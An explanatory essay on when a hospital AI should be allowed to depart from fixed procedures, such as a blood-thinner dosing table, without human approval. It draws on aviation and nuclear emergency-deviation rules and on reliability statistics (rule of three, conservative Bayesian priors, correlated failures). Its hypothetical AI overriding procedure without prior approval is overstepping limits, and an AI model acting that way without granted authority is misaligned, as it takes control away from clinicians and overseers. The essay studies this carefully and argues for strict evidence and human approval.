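# How much track record an AI should have before it may override fixed procedures

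## What it means for an AI to override a fixed procedure

A fixed procedure is a written rule or protocol for what to do in a given kind of case. Hospitals have dosing tables, airlines have checklists for smoke in the cockpit, and software teams have checks that every change must pass before release. Until recently, only a person could choose not to follow the procedure, and that person answered for the choice. AI systems are now beginning to make decisions that procedures or human checks used to determine, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. This raises the largely statistical question of how long and how clean a record an AI should have before an organisation lets it depart from a procedure without asking.

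Fixed procedures are useful for several reasons. A nurse who starts at midnight knows what the day shift did because both shifts used the same table. Much of a rulebook also records past experience, including rules that people added after accidents. When a case goes badly, an investigator can compare what people did with what the procedure prescribed, which is much harder if everyone used their own judgment.

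There is some evidence that departing from procedures is dangerous, but it is weaker than it looks. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) cites a 1987 study by Lautman and Gallimore that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that uneventful work may contain proportionally just as many deviations. If so, finding deviations before accidents does little to show that they are dangerous.

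### Why every rulebook runs out

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula, fitted to several hundred past cases, gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the cases used to fit it.

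Meehl is best known for a 1954 review in which simple statistical rules matched or outperformed trained clinicians in nearly every comparison. People who are allowed to override a formula for exceptions like the broken leg tend to find too many, and each false one makes their predictions less accurate. Meehl's example shows that real exceptions exist, but only evidence about a particular judge, human or machine, can establish whether that judge can recognise them.

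The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, holds each plant to detailed "technical specifications". During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the specifications prohibited a step that was needed. The accumulators, tanks that discharge water into the reactor when pressure drops, had to be isolated so that they would not also push nitrogen into the core. Nobody had foreseen this during licensing, as the NRC (1982) explained when it proposed to let plants depart from the specifications in an emergency. The NRC also listed other ways procedures can fail: two procedures can conflict when several things break at once, an accident can take a different course from the one the procedure's author pictured, and a routine test can fall due during an emergency and distract the crew.

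Writing more rules is of limited help. Dekker recounts that after US fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters sent out several inches of new rules so that it could never happen again. Dekker objects that no procedure can specify all the circumstances in which it applies. Somebody still has to judge whether a case is the kind the procedure's author had in mind.

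### The dosing example, and what counts as an override

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A hospital gives a blood thinner by continuous drip. Its written protocol is a table that gives the drip rate for a patient's weight and latest clotting test result. Too much of the drug may cause bleeding, and too little may allow a clot to form. The hospital also runs an AI that reads the whole chart and can control the pump. The hospital has to decide whether the AI may ever set a rate other than the one in the table.

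Suppose a test result suggests that a patient's blood is barely clotting. The table prescribes a pause in the drip. But the chart shows that the nurse drew the sample from the same arm as the drip, so the tube probably contained the drug itself and the result is worthless. If the AI keeps the drip running, that is an *override*: an action by the AI that departs from what the fixed procedure prescribes, taken without prior human approval. (In hospital software the word more often means the reverse, a clinician dismissing a computer's alert.)

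The AI could have taken a milder step, such as messaging the pharmacist to propose keeping the drip running. That is a recommendation, because the pharmacist still decides. Or it could have paused the drip as the table prescribes and paged a doctor, which is an escalation. The hospital's drug committee could also add a line to the protocol about samples from the drip arm. That would change the rule itself, so an AI that kept the drip running the following week would be obeying it.

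A thousand good recommendations count as evidence about an AI and a pharmacist working together, because the pharmacist may have caught the bad ones. An AI that departs from the same line of the table every day for the same reason has probably found a fault in the table, and it is usually better to correct the table. The NRC made this distinction in 1982. Its permission to depart from a licence in an emergency did not apply when there was time to amend the licence. The NRC also did not require its own staff to concur in a departure, since that would amount to amending the licence on the spot and would shift the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator.

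### Two errors

An AI makes a *wrong override* when it departs from the rule but following it would have been better. If the blood sample was sound after all, the AI has kept a blood thinner flowing into a patient already at risk of bleeding. It makes a *missed override* when it follows the rule but departing from it would have been better. For example, the AI pauses the drip because of an invalid result, and the patient develops a clot.

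Dekker describes the same pair of errors among people, using the 1998 crash of a passenger jet near Halifax, Nova Scotia. The crew smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. It is hard to establish that this was a missed override, even though it looks like one in hindsight. The crew did not know how bad the fire was or whether they could land without dumping fuel, and nobody can test the co-pilot's plan. Most claims about missed overrides have this weakness, because the alternative was never tried.

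An organisation that punishes deviation from procedure tends to get people who wait for more proof before they adapt, which can be fatal in an emergency. One that gives people latitude without the skill to use it tends to get more failed adaptations. Dekker proposes training people to judge when to adapt, though he concedes that how to do this remains elusive. An AI with a threshold for overriding procedures faces the same tradeoff. Raising the threshold reduces failed adaptations but increases failures to adapt, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better ability to tell when a procedure should be overridden reduces both.

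A wrong override is also easier to detect than a missed one, because it leaves a logged action that breaks a written rule, while a missed override looks like compliance. An AI that never overrides will have no wrong overrides on its record, but it may still be letting patients come to harm that a competent pharmacist would have prevented.

### How pilots and reactor operators get this authority

US law already allows some people to break rules. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of Part 91's general operating and flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then send a written report if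 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses this authority to depart from an air traffic clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

The nuclear rule is tighter. Before it existed, NRC regulations allowed no departure from a licence, and plants were reluctant to break their licences even to protect the public. Now 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a plant take reasonable action outside its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would protect people adequately or equally well. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must then report it within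 an hour under 10 CFR 50.72. In its 1982 proposal, the NRC expected plants to use the permission rarely, promised to review each use carefully, and said it would take enforcement action only where the plant had acted unreasonably. It also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify.

This authority depends less on a count of past cases than one might guess. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires airline pilots in the United States, including first officers, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, with a minimum age of 23 and 1,500 hours of flying. Those hours are required to fly for an airline, but the emergency authority in 14 CFR 91.3 has no minimum and belongs to whoever is in command of the aircraft. Under 10 CFR 55.31, an applicant for a reactor operator's license must have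 performed only five or more significant manipulations of the controls, and may do them on a simulator.

Five successes provide almost no evidence about rare disasters, so the assurance has to come from somewhere else. Applicants for an operator's licence complete a training programme, a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. Senior operators are also tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications and on choosing the right procedure in an emergency. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in 1982, wanted senior operators to make these decisions because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis of the specifications. The NRC has not followed this reasoning fully, however, and also gives some weight to rank and answerability. Its draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*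 (2008) passes the decision to more senior staff if they are available, even if they don't hold an operator's licence.

The permission is also backed by insurance. Paragraph (w) of the Code of Federal Regulations section on reactor licences requires a power plant to take reasonable steps to obtain $1.06 billion of insurance, or the amount generally available if that is less, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the site after an accident.

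### What an AI lacks

An AI could take the operator's written examination, and a current one would probably do well, but the result would mean less than it does for a person. Examiners can draw on decades of experience of how people with similar results later behaved at real plants. We do not yet have comparable experience linking an AI's examination answers to what it will do at the drug pump on an unusual night.

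Nothing directly replaces personal liability when an AI overrides a procedure. A pilot can lose a licence and a career, and is also on board the plane. An AI has no such stake, so the hospital or the developer has to answer for its overrides, and either may profit from a record that looks good. Insurance and contracts can cover part of this gap in liability. Copies of one AI can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a captain's bad judgment affects one flight.

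A hospital could copy the emergency conditions into the AI's permissions almost word for word. But for people, the emergency itself provides much of the justification for an override. When the nuclear rule applies, nobody can see an adequate course of action inside the rulebook, so a departure doesn't have to be very good to improve on following it. The dosing AI would be working on ordinary wards, where the table is usually right. A standing permission to override there is broader than anything 14 CFR 91.3 or 10 CFR 50.54 gives anyone, and the AI's track record would have to provide much of the justification that the emergency otherwise would.

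In the newer US framework for commercial nuclear reactors, *Facility licensee requirements* (10 CFR 53.740) allows an automated control system to refuse a demand for a change in power output when meeting it could challenge safe operation. But the section keeps the older conditions for emergency departures from the licence, and a qualified human must still approve any such departure first.

### The vocabulary of a track record

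A *track record* is the set of a system's logged past cases, with their outcomes and the conditions in which they arose. To interpret it, the hospital must first define failure, for example as a serious bleed or clot within two days of an override. A *clean case* is a logged case with no such failure. The override in a clean case may still have been wrong, since the AI may wrongly keep the drip running and the patient may be lucky. A patient may also bleed after an override that was better than following the table.

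The *failure rate* is the probability that one override ends in a failure of the defined kind. Nobody observes this rate directly, and it could be well above zero even after ten overrides without a failure. If each override independently had a 10% chance of failure, a run of ten would still have no failures about 35% of the time, so such a run is only weak evidence against a rate of 10%.

A *confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that the observed cases do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For ten overrides without a failure, it is about 26%, because at that rate ten in a row would succeed only about one time in twenty. People often misread the bound as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. The calculation uses only the ten cases and leaves out anything else the hospital knows about the AI.

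That other knowledge determines someone's *prior confidence*, the probability they assign to the system being safe enough before counting its operating record. It might come from laboratory tests, the AI's design, or experience with similar systems. Two hospitals with the same ten clean cases can reasonably reach different conclusions if they began with different prior confidence. Five manipulations are enough for a reactor operator's licence because the examinations, and long experience with human operators, have already made the NRC fairly confident. People disagree about how high prior confidence in an AI should be, and those who set it low will want a much longer record.

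## How the stakes set the failure rate to be shown

How long a record the hospital should ask for depends on how low a failure rate it needs, and that depends on what an override can gain and lose. Suppose an override gains *b* on average, leaving catastrophes aside, and a catastrophe costs *L*. If a fraction *p* of overrides end in catastrophe, each override is worth *b* − *pL* on average. This is positive only when

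*p* < *b*/*L*

In the dosing example, say that an override saves the patient one day in hospital on average, and that a fatal bleed costs 10,000 days of life, or about 27 years. The ceiling is then 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, 10,000 overrides save 10,000 hospital days and lose 10,000 days through one death. At 1 in 20,000 the average override is still worth half a day, and at 1 in 5,000 it loses a day. (Patients sometimes bleed to death under the table too, so *p* should count only the extra deaths.)

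The inputs to this division are debatable. The example assumes a day in hospital is as bad as a lost day of life. If the hospital thinks it is only a tenth as bad, the ceiling falls to 1 in 100,000. The ceiling is much higher for an override with a 1% chance of saving a life. That chance is worth about 100 days, so the override can carry a 1 in 100 risk of causing a death. This is one reason it can make sense to give pilots and reactor operators broad authority in emergencies. It also means that a hospital shouldn't set one ceiling for all overrides together, because the benefits of a few lifesaving ones could hide many that aren't worth their risk.

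### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs a single finite figure for *L*, and often nobody has one. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure that the worst outcome would lose 10,000 days, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it would lose a million. The average loss is then 19,900 days, and the ceiling roughly halves because of an outcome that probably can't happen. If the possible loss has no limit, the ceiling falls to zero. A ceiling of zero isn't much help either, since following the rule may carry some risk of the same loss.

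Using averages also means assuming that the hospital can keep going after a catastrophe, so that later gains make up for it. An AI that makes 50 overrides a day makes about 18,250 a year. If its failure rate were just under the ceiling, it would kill nearly two patients a year, and the formula would still show a small net benefit. But if a single catastrophe would close the hospital, there would be no later gains, and at that failure rate the hospital would have only about a 16% chance of getting through the first year.

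The overall failure rate can be below the ceiling while the rate for one group of patients is far above it. Suppose the AI causes one death per 20,000 overrides, which is half the ceiling, but every death is among the 5% of patients with failing kidneys. Their rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the ceiling, while everyone else gets the shorter stays with none of the deaths.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, presses this point against the car industry in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. He imagines robotaxis that cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has just run a red light. He doubts the public would accept this, and he thinks it would be right not to. He rejects any single weighted total of harm because it lets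 safety gains for one group offset losses for another. He would instead require a car to meet each of several minimum requirements, including no worse overall harm than human drivers and no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group.

In that example, though, insisting on the second requirement would mean 30,000 more deaths a year until someone fixed the cars. Koopman accepts that his approach may at first save somewhat fewer lives. His argument is also partly about what the public will tolerate, which is a different question from what is best for the public. Still, a patient with failing kidneys has a reasonable complaint if the hospital knows about the pattern and carries on.

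Finally, the formula doesn't account for whether deaths come singly or together. One AI might cause a death every 20,000 overrides. Another might cause none except when it receives a faulty update, about once in 2 million overrides, that kills 100 patients across many hospitals in a weekend. Their average rates are the same, but the second AI would have a spotless record for most of its time in use, and the hospitals would have little chance to learn from the first death before the others followed.

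### Absolute ceilings

These problems give regulators reasons to set ceilings that a large expected benefit cannot raise. An absolute ceiling limits the total harm, and if it applies to each group separately, it also protects the minority. It also means the regulator doesn't have to rely on an estimate of *b* from a company that profits from a high one.

Aviation has the best-known ceilings. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets them for failures of an airliner's systems, according to how bad the effects would be:

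| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

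The rates are averages over the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and guessed that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That left one per 10 million hours for all systems. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which comes to one per billion flight hours.

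This derivation starts from the accident rate of the time and divides it up so that adding more safety-critical systems doesn't make flying more dangerous. It doesn't estimate the benefits of flying. A hospital could do the same. If it will tolerate one death in ten years from all of the AI's overrides, and the AI makes 18,250 overrides a year, the ceiling on the failure rate is about 1 in 180,000, which is 18 times stricter than the break-even rate. If the hospital later allows ten kinds of override, each kind is allowed a tenth of the total risk.

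Copying the one-in-a-billion figure itself would be a mistake. The FAA doesn't treat it as a target for accident rates, and doesn't accept it as sufficient alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and failures count as single unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Failures caused by one flaw in an AI that runs in 200 hospitals would not be independent, so they would count as a single failure. The FAA's numbers are also meant for hazards whose probability engineers can calculate from the failure rates of parts. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, and an AI misreading a patient's chart seems closer to a crew error than to a worn-out valve.

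### The cost of waiting

A strict ceiling on the failure rate can also lead to deaths by preventing helpful overrides. Suppose the dosing AI's true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. Each override then gains an average of 0.8 days after allowing for deaths, so patients lose 14,600 days for every year of delay, equivalent to about one and a half deaths.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated this kind of loss for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how they compared early and late introduction in 500 scenarios. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve as they cover more miles. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles travelled by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million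 lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long run in every scenario, and in the near term in most.

These figures are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies both, along with the growth in traffic and the future safety of ordinary cars, and the model works out the deaths. Kalra herself thought that the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. She also pointed out that there was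 no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. (Her husband was president of a self-driving car company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered allowing cars that were not yet as safe as human drivers if this would make them improve faster. The case for this depends largely on whether they do improve. Koopman notes that we let 18-year-olds drive, but they are a small share of drivers and mature within a few years. If driverless cars that drove like 18-year-olds filled the roads, driving could be more dangerous for a long time. A software update can also introduce a serious new fault, so past improvement doesn't guarantee further improvement.

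The argument for early use seems weaker for the dosing AI than for cars. Much of the gap between the two RAND scenarios appears to come from slow adoption, since replacing the cars on the road takes decades and an early start lets that begin sooner. A hospital can switch on new software across all its wards in weeks, so by waiting it loses only the gains it would have made during the wait. Early use would have a further benefit only if the developer learned things from real overrides that it couldn't learn in tests.

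### Thresholds that depend on the disease

Drug regulators face the same choice between two errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally expects a trial that an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the FDA's standard.

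An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), gives each disease a severity between 0 and 1, based on deaths and disability under existing treatments. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm to each patient from rejecting a drug that works is set equal to the severity of the disease, and the harm from approving one that doesn't is set at 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment. The same break-even formula, applied to approving a drug instead of a single override, makes approval worthwhile for a pancreatic cancer drug with a 9% chance of working (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71)), whereas a prostate cancer drug needs a chance above 58%.

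The results are sensitive to the starting assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave every drug a 50% chance of working before its trial. If that chance is 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and an ineffective drug would pass more often than not. A company with a drug to sell would therefore have a reason to argue for 60%. One safeguard is to demand a source for the number. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft treats such prior probabilities as information from before the study, while critics often see them as subjective belief. A looser threshold might also attract weaker candidates, which would make the 50% too generous.

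I think the flat 0.07 is the more serious problem for our purposes, because the model leaves out drugs that are fine for most patients but disastrous for a few, which is the kind of risk the dosing AI poses. But the model's main lesson still applies to the hospital, which can reasonably accept weaker evidence for overrides that help patients with few other options than for overrides that send people home a day early.

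### Why 95%, and when to keep testing

The usual requirement of 95% confidence also reflects a judgment about the stakes. At that level, an AI whose true failure rate is exactly at the ceiling would pass by luck 5% of the time. A stricter level lets fewer unreliable AIs through but makes reliable ones wait longer, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 95% over 90% or 99%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo show this by working backwards from a conventional trial, which has a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. They find that this design would be best for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 that affects some 17,500 people. All 25 major causes of death they studied were more severe.

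The hospital can do a similar calculation. Suppose the AI is either good, causing one death per 50,000 overrides, or bad, causing one per 2,000. On average, an override gains 0.8 days if the AI is good and loses 4 if it is bad, so permission is worthwhile on average once the hospital is 83% sure that the AI is good. If the bad AI would cause one death per 500 overrides, the hospital has to be 96% sure. The required assurance therefore rises with the stakes, although these probabilities include the hospital's prior confidence and so aren't interchangeable with a 95% confidence bound.

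Even a hospital that is sure enough to give permission may gain more by testing for longer. Say it is 90% sure that the AI is good and expects to use it for five years. If it gives permission now and never reviews the decision, it can expect to gain 29,200 days. If it first spends a year on tests that reliably distinguish a good AI from a bad one, while still following the table, it can expect to gain 52,560 days over the remaining four years.

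But a bad AI would cause about nine deaths a year, and someone would probably notice. If the hospital would withdraw it after a year, immediate permission has the better total, at 58,400 days. It also carries a one in ten chance of about nine deaths that tests would have prevented. An ethics committee could reasonably reject it because of that risk, despite the better total.

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and there is enough time left to benefit from it. In the drug model, each extra patient in a trial delays an effective drug for everyone with the disease. The best trial for pancreatic cancer therefore has 1,027 patients in each arm, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer. An AI may not stay in use for long after testing. If the developer will replace the dosing AI in a year, a year of tests would produce a reliable result only when the hospital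 is about to stop using the software.

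## What a run of cases without failure proves

Suppose the hospital settles on a ceiling of one death per 10,000 overrides. It then needs to know how many overrides without a death would show that the AI is below that ceiling. Call the failure rate *p*, and assume for now that it never changes and that the outcome of one override has no bearing on the next. Each override has a chance of 1 − *p* of going cleanly, so the chance of *n* clean overrides in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

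(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, after n cases without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 clean cases and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. The rule is rough for short runs. After ten clean overrides, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

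A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 overrides without a failure. At 50 a day, that takes 20 months. The stricter ceiling of one death in ten years would take 30 years without a death, because the rule always requires three times the period in which the hospital will tolerate one failure.

The number grows once a patient has died. The bound is then the death rate that would produce that many deaths or fewer only 5% of the time.

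| Deaths so far | Overrides needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 47,400 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 77,500 | 4.2 years |

These figures assume that the hospital fixed the number of overrides in advance. If it plans for 30,000 and extends the test to 47,400 after a death, an AI exactly at the ceiling has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

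Requiring a record with no deaths also rejects many good AIs. An AI that causes one death per 50,000 overrides has a fifth of the ceiling rate, but it still has a 45% chance of causing at least one death in 30,000 overrides. If the hospital instead plans for 63,000 overrides and allows up to two deaths, this AI passes 87% of the time, while an AI at the ceiling still passes only 5% of the time. The longer test takes almost two more years.

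### Very low failure rates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

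Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If they really are 20% better, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But the 275 million miles come from the exact formula, and the 11 billion miles would include about 100 deaths, enough for a bell curve to work reasonably well.

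Common harms are much easier to study. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse.

The aviation ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is at the other extreme. Two papers from 1993 explain why operating experience alone cannot establish rates this low. Ladkin (2005) notes that they reached the same limit by different statistical methods. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

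The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), treats such requirements as meaningful. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years, which seems a reasonable standard to require. A manufacturer may even meet it, but nobody can confirm that by watching the aircraft fly.

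Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults along the way. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Common faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

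Faster testing can help in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that receives one input a day, testing each input in a tenth of a second cuts the wait from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The dosing AI also receives inputs slowly, and a computer could feed it thousands of old charts overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, the tester also has to determine whether each answer was right. An old chart on which the nurse paused the drip doesn't show whether the patient would have bled if the drip had kept running. Replaying charts can reveal that the AI misreads them, but it can't produce the clean cases that the rule of three requires.

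### Counting what the hospital already believes

Bayesian inference includes the hospital's prior confidence, which the rule of three leaves out. The assessor gives a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as cases come in. But nobody has evidence for a complete set of starting probabilities, so the assessor has to invent some of them. When the record contains few failures or none, the invented ones can determine the answer.

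Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the 275 million miles. The assessor states only two beliefs. The first is that they are 90% confident the car meets the goal of being at least 100 times safer than human drivers, with at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The second is that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. The assessor doesn't say how the 90% is spread over the rates that meet the goal, or how bad the car might be if it misses the goal.

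The next step is to find the prior that fits these beliefs and is least favourable to the car. A clean record raises confidence only to the extent that a good car is more likely than a bad one to produce it, so the least favourable prior makes good and bad cars as similar as possible. It puts the 90% on the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, because a much worse car would probably have killed someone already.

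After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the goal and *p* is the human rate. The arithmetic is easier in odds. A prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. It takes 69 million miles to do this. A car at the goal would get through that distance without a death 99% of the time, and a car at the human rate would do so 47% of the time.

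A test that a bad car passes 47% of the time is very weak by the standards of the rule of three. It is sufficient here because the assessor was nearly convinced at the start. With a prior confidence of 10%, the test would have to multiply the odds by 171, which would take 476 million miles. At 50% it would take 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and at 95% it would take none.

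In the dosing example, a hospital might be 90% sure that the AI causes at most one death per million overrides, 100 times below the ceiling. It would then need about 7,500 clean overrides, or five months. If it were only 10% sure, it would need 52,000, or nearly three years.

After a single death, the least favourable assumption is that a good car is almost perfect, because a death would then almost certainly mean that the car is a bad one. With 90% prior confidence, the same method now requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for an ordinary 95% bound. If the best rate the assessor considers possible is one death per 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the requirement falls to about 920 million. Because the result depends so heavily on this choice, an assessor who expects some failures should try to justify a more detailed prior before the test starts.

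### Where prior confidence could come from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that an assessor could base initial confidence in a system on the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Failure-free simulation could then add to that confidence.

For an AI that learned its behaviour from data, the history of earlier models is short, and a new model may differ from the last one in ways that nobody can list. Most of the established methods for checking that a design is correct also don't work for machine learning. And the history is informative only if each earlier model has a long record. To show with 95% confidence that even one earlier dosing AI caused at most one death per million overrides, its users would need 3 million overrides that caused no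 deaths.

A more promising source is a simple backstop that does not use machine learning. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A hospital could use a pump that refuses any rate above a fixed maximum, whatever the AI orders. This would justify strong confidence that the AI will never cause a massive overdose. It would justify much less confidence about the patient with the suspect blood sample, because an ordinary drip rate can be fatal if the blood really is barely clotting, and a simple program can't tell which arm the nurse drew the sample from.

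It is plausible to have 90% confidence that the rate is at most one-hundredth of the ceiling when a backstop covers most of the ways an override could kill, but it is hard to see what would support that confidence today when the AI's judgment is the only protection.

### After a failure and a fix

Suppose a patient dies at override 5,000, and the developer finds the cause and corrects the software. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the count from zero can be less strict than keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assuming that the fix changed nothing.

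Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, restate the result with an example in which the software must have about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 cases correctly. If every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, this takes 4,602 cases without failure. After one failure it takes 9,229 cases in total, and after two it takes 13,855. Restarting the count after one failure would require fewer cases. The failure can come no later than case 4,602, so the total would be at most 9,204, and much lower if the failure came early. With the conservative priors that Salako and Muhammad also use, the requirement is between 39,000 and 47,000 cases even with no failures.

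Whether keeping a death in the record is stricter than restarting the count depends on what the hospital wants to show. For the 95% bound, it also depends on when the death happened. A hospital that keeps one death in the record needs 47,400 overrides in total, whenever the death happened. If it restarts the count instead, it needs 35,000 in total after a death at override 5,000, or 55,000 after a death at override 25,000.

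Repeated restarts are more dangerous. Suppose an AI's death rate is exactly at the ceiling, and its developer restarts the count after every death by announcing a fix that doesn't work. The AI will eventually make 30,000 clean overrides in a row by luck. On average this takes 190,000 overrides and 19 deaths, but the record since the last restart shows no deaths.

Even the assumption that a fix changed nothing may be too generous. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. (How much the cases from before the change are still worth is a separate question.)

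### Copies that fail together

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. If 200 hospitals use the same dosing AI, they can collect 30,000 overrides in three days, while one hospital would need 20 months. The three days are just as informative about some failures, such as errors with a rare combination of illnesses, because 200 hospitals will see many different patients and some of them may have that combination. But three days will include few software updates or changes of laboratory equipment, and no change of season, so they provide little evidence about failures caused by these.

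Suppose again that an AI causes deaths in batches of 100, and that the fault behind them appears once in a million overrides, which puts the average exactly at the ceiling. The AI would have a 97% chance of getting through 30,000 overrides without a death, compared with 5% if the deaths were independent. The hospitals would need 3 million overrides to bring that chance down to 5%. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence had a significant impact on conservative estimates.

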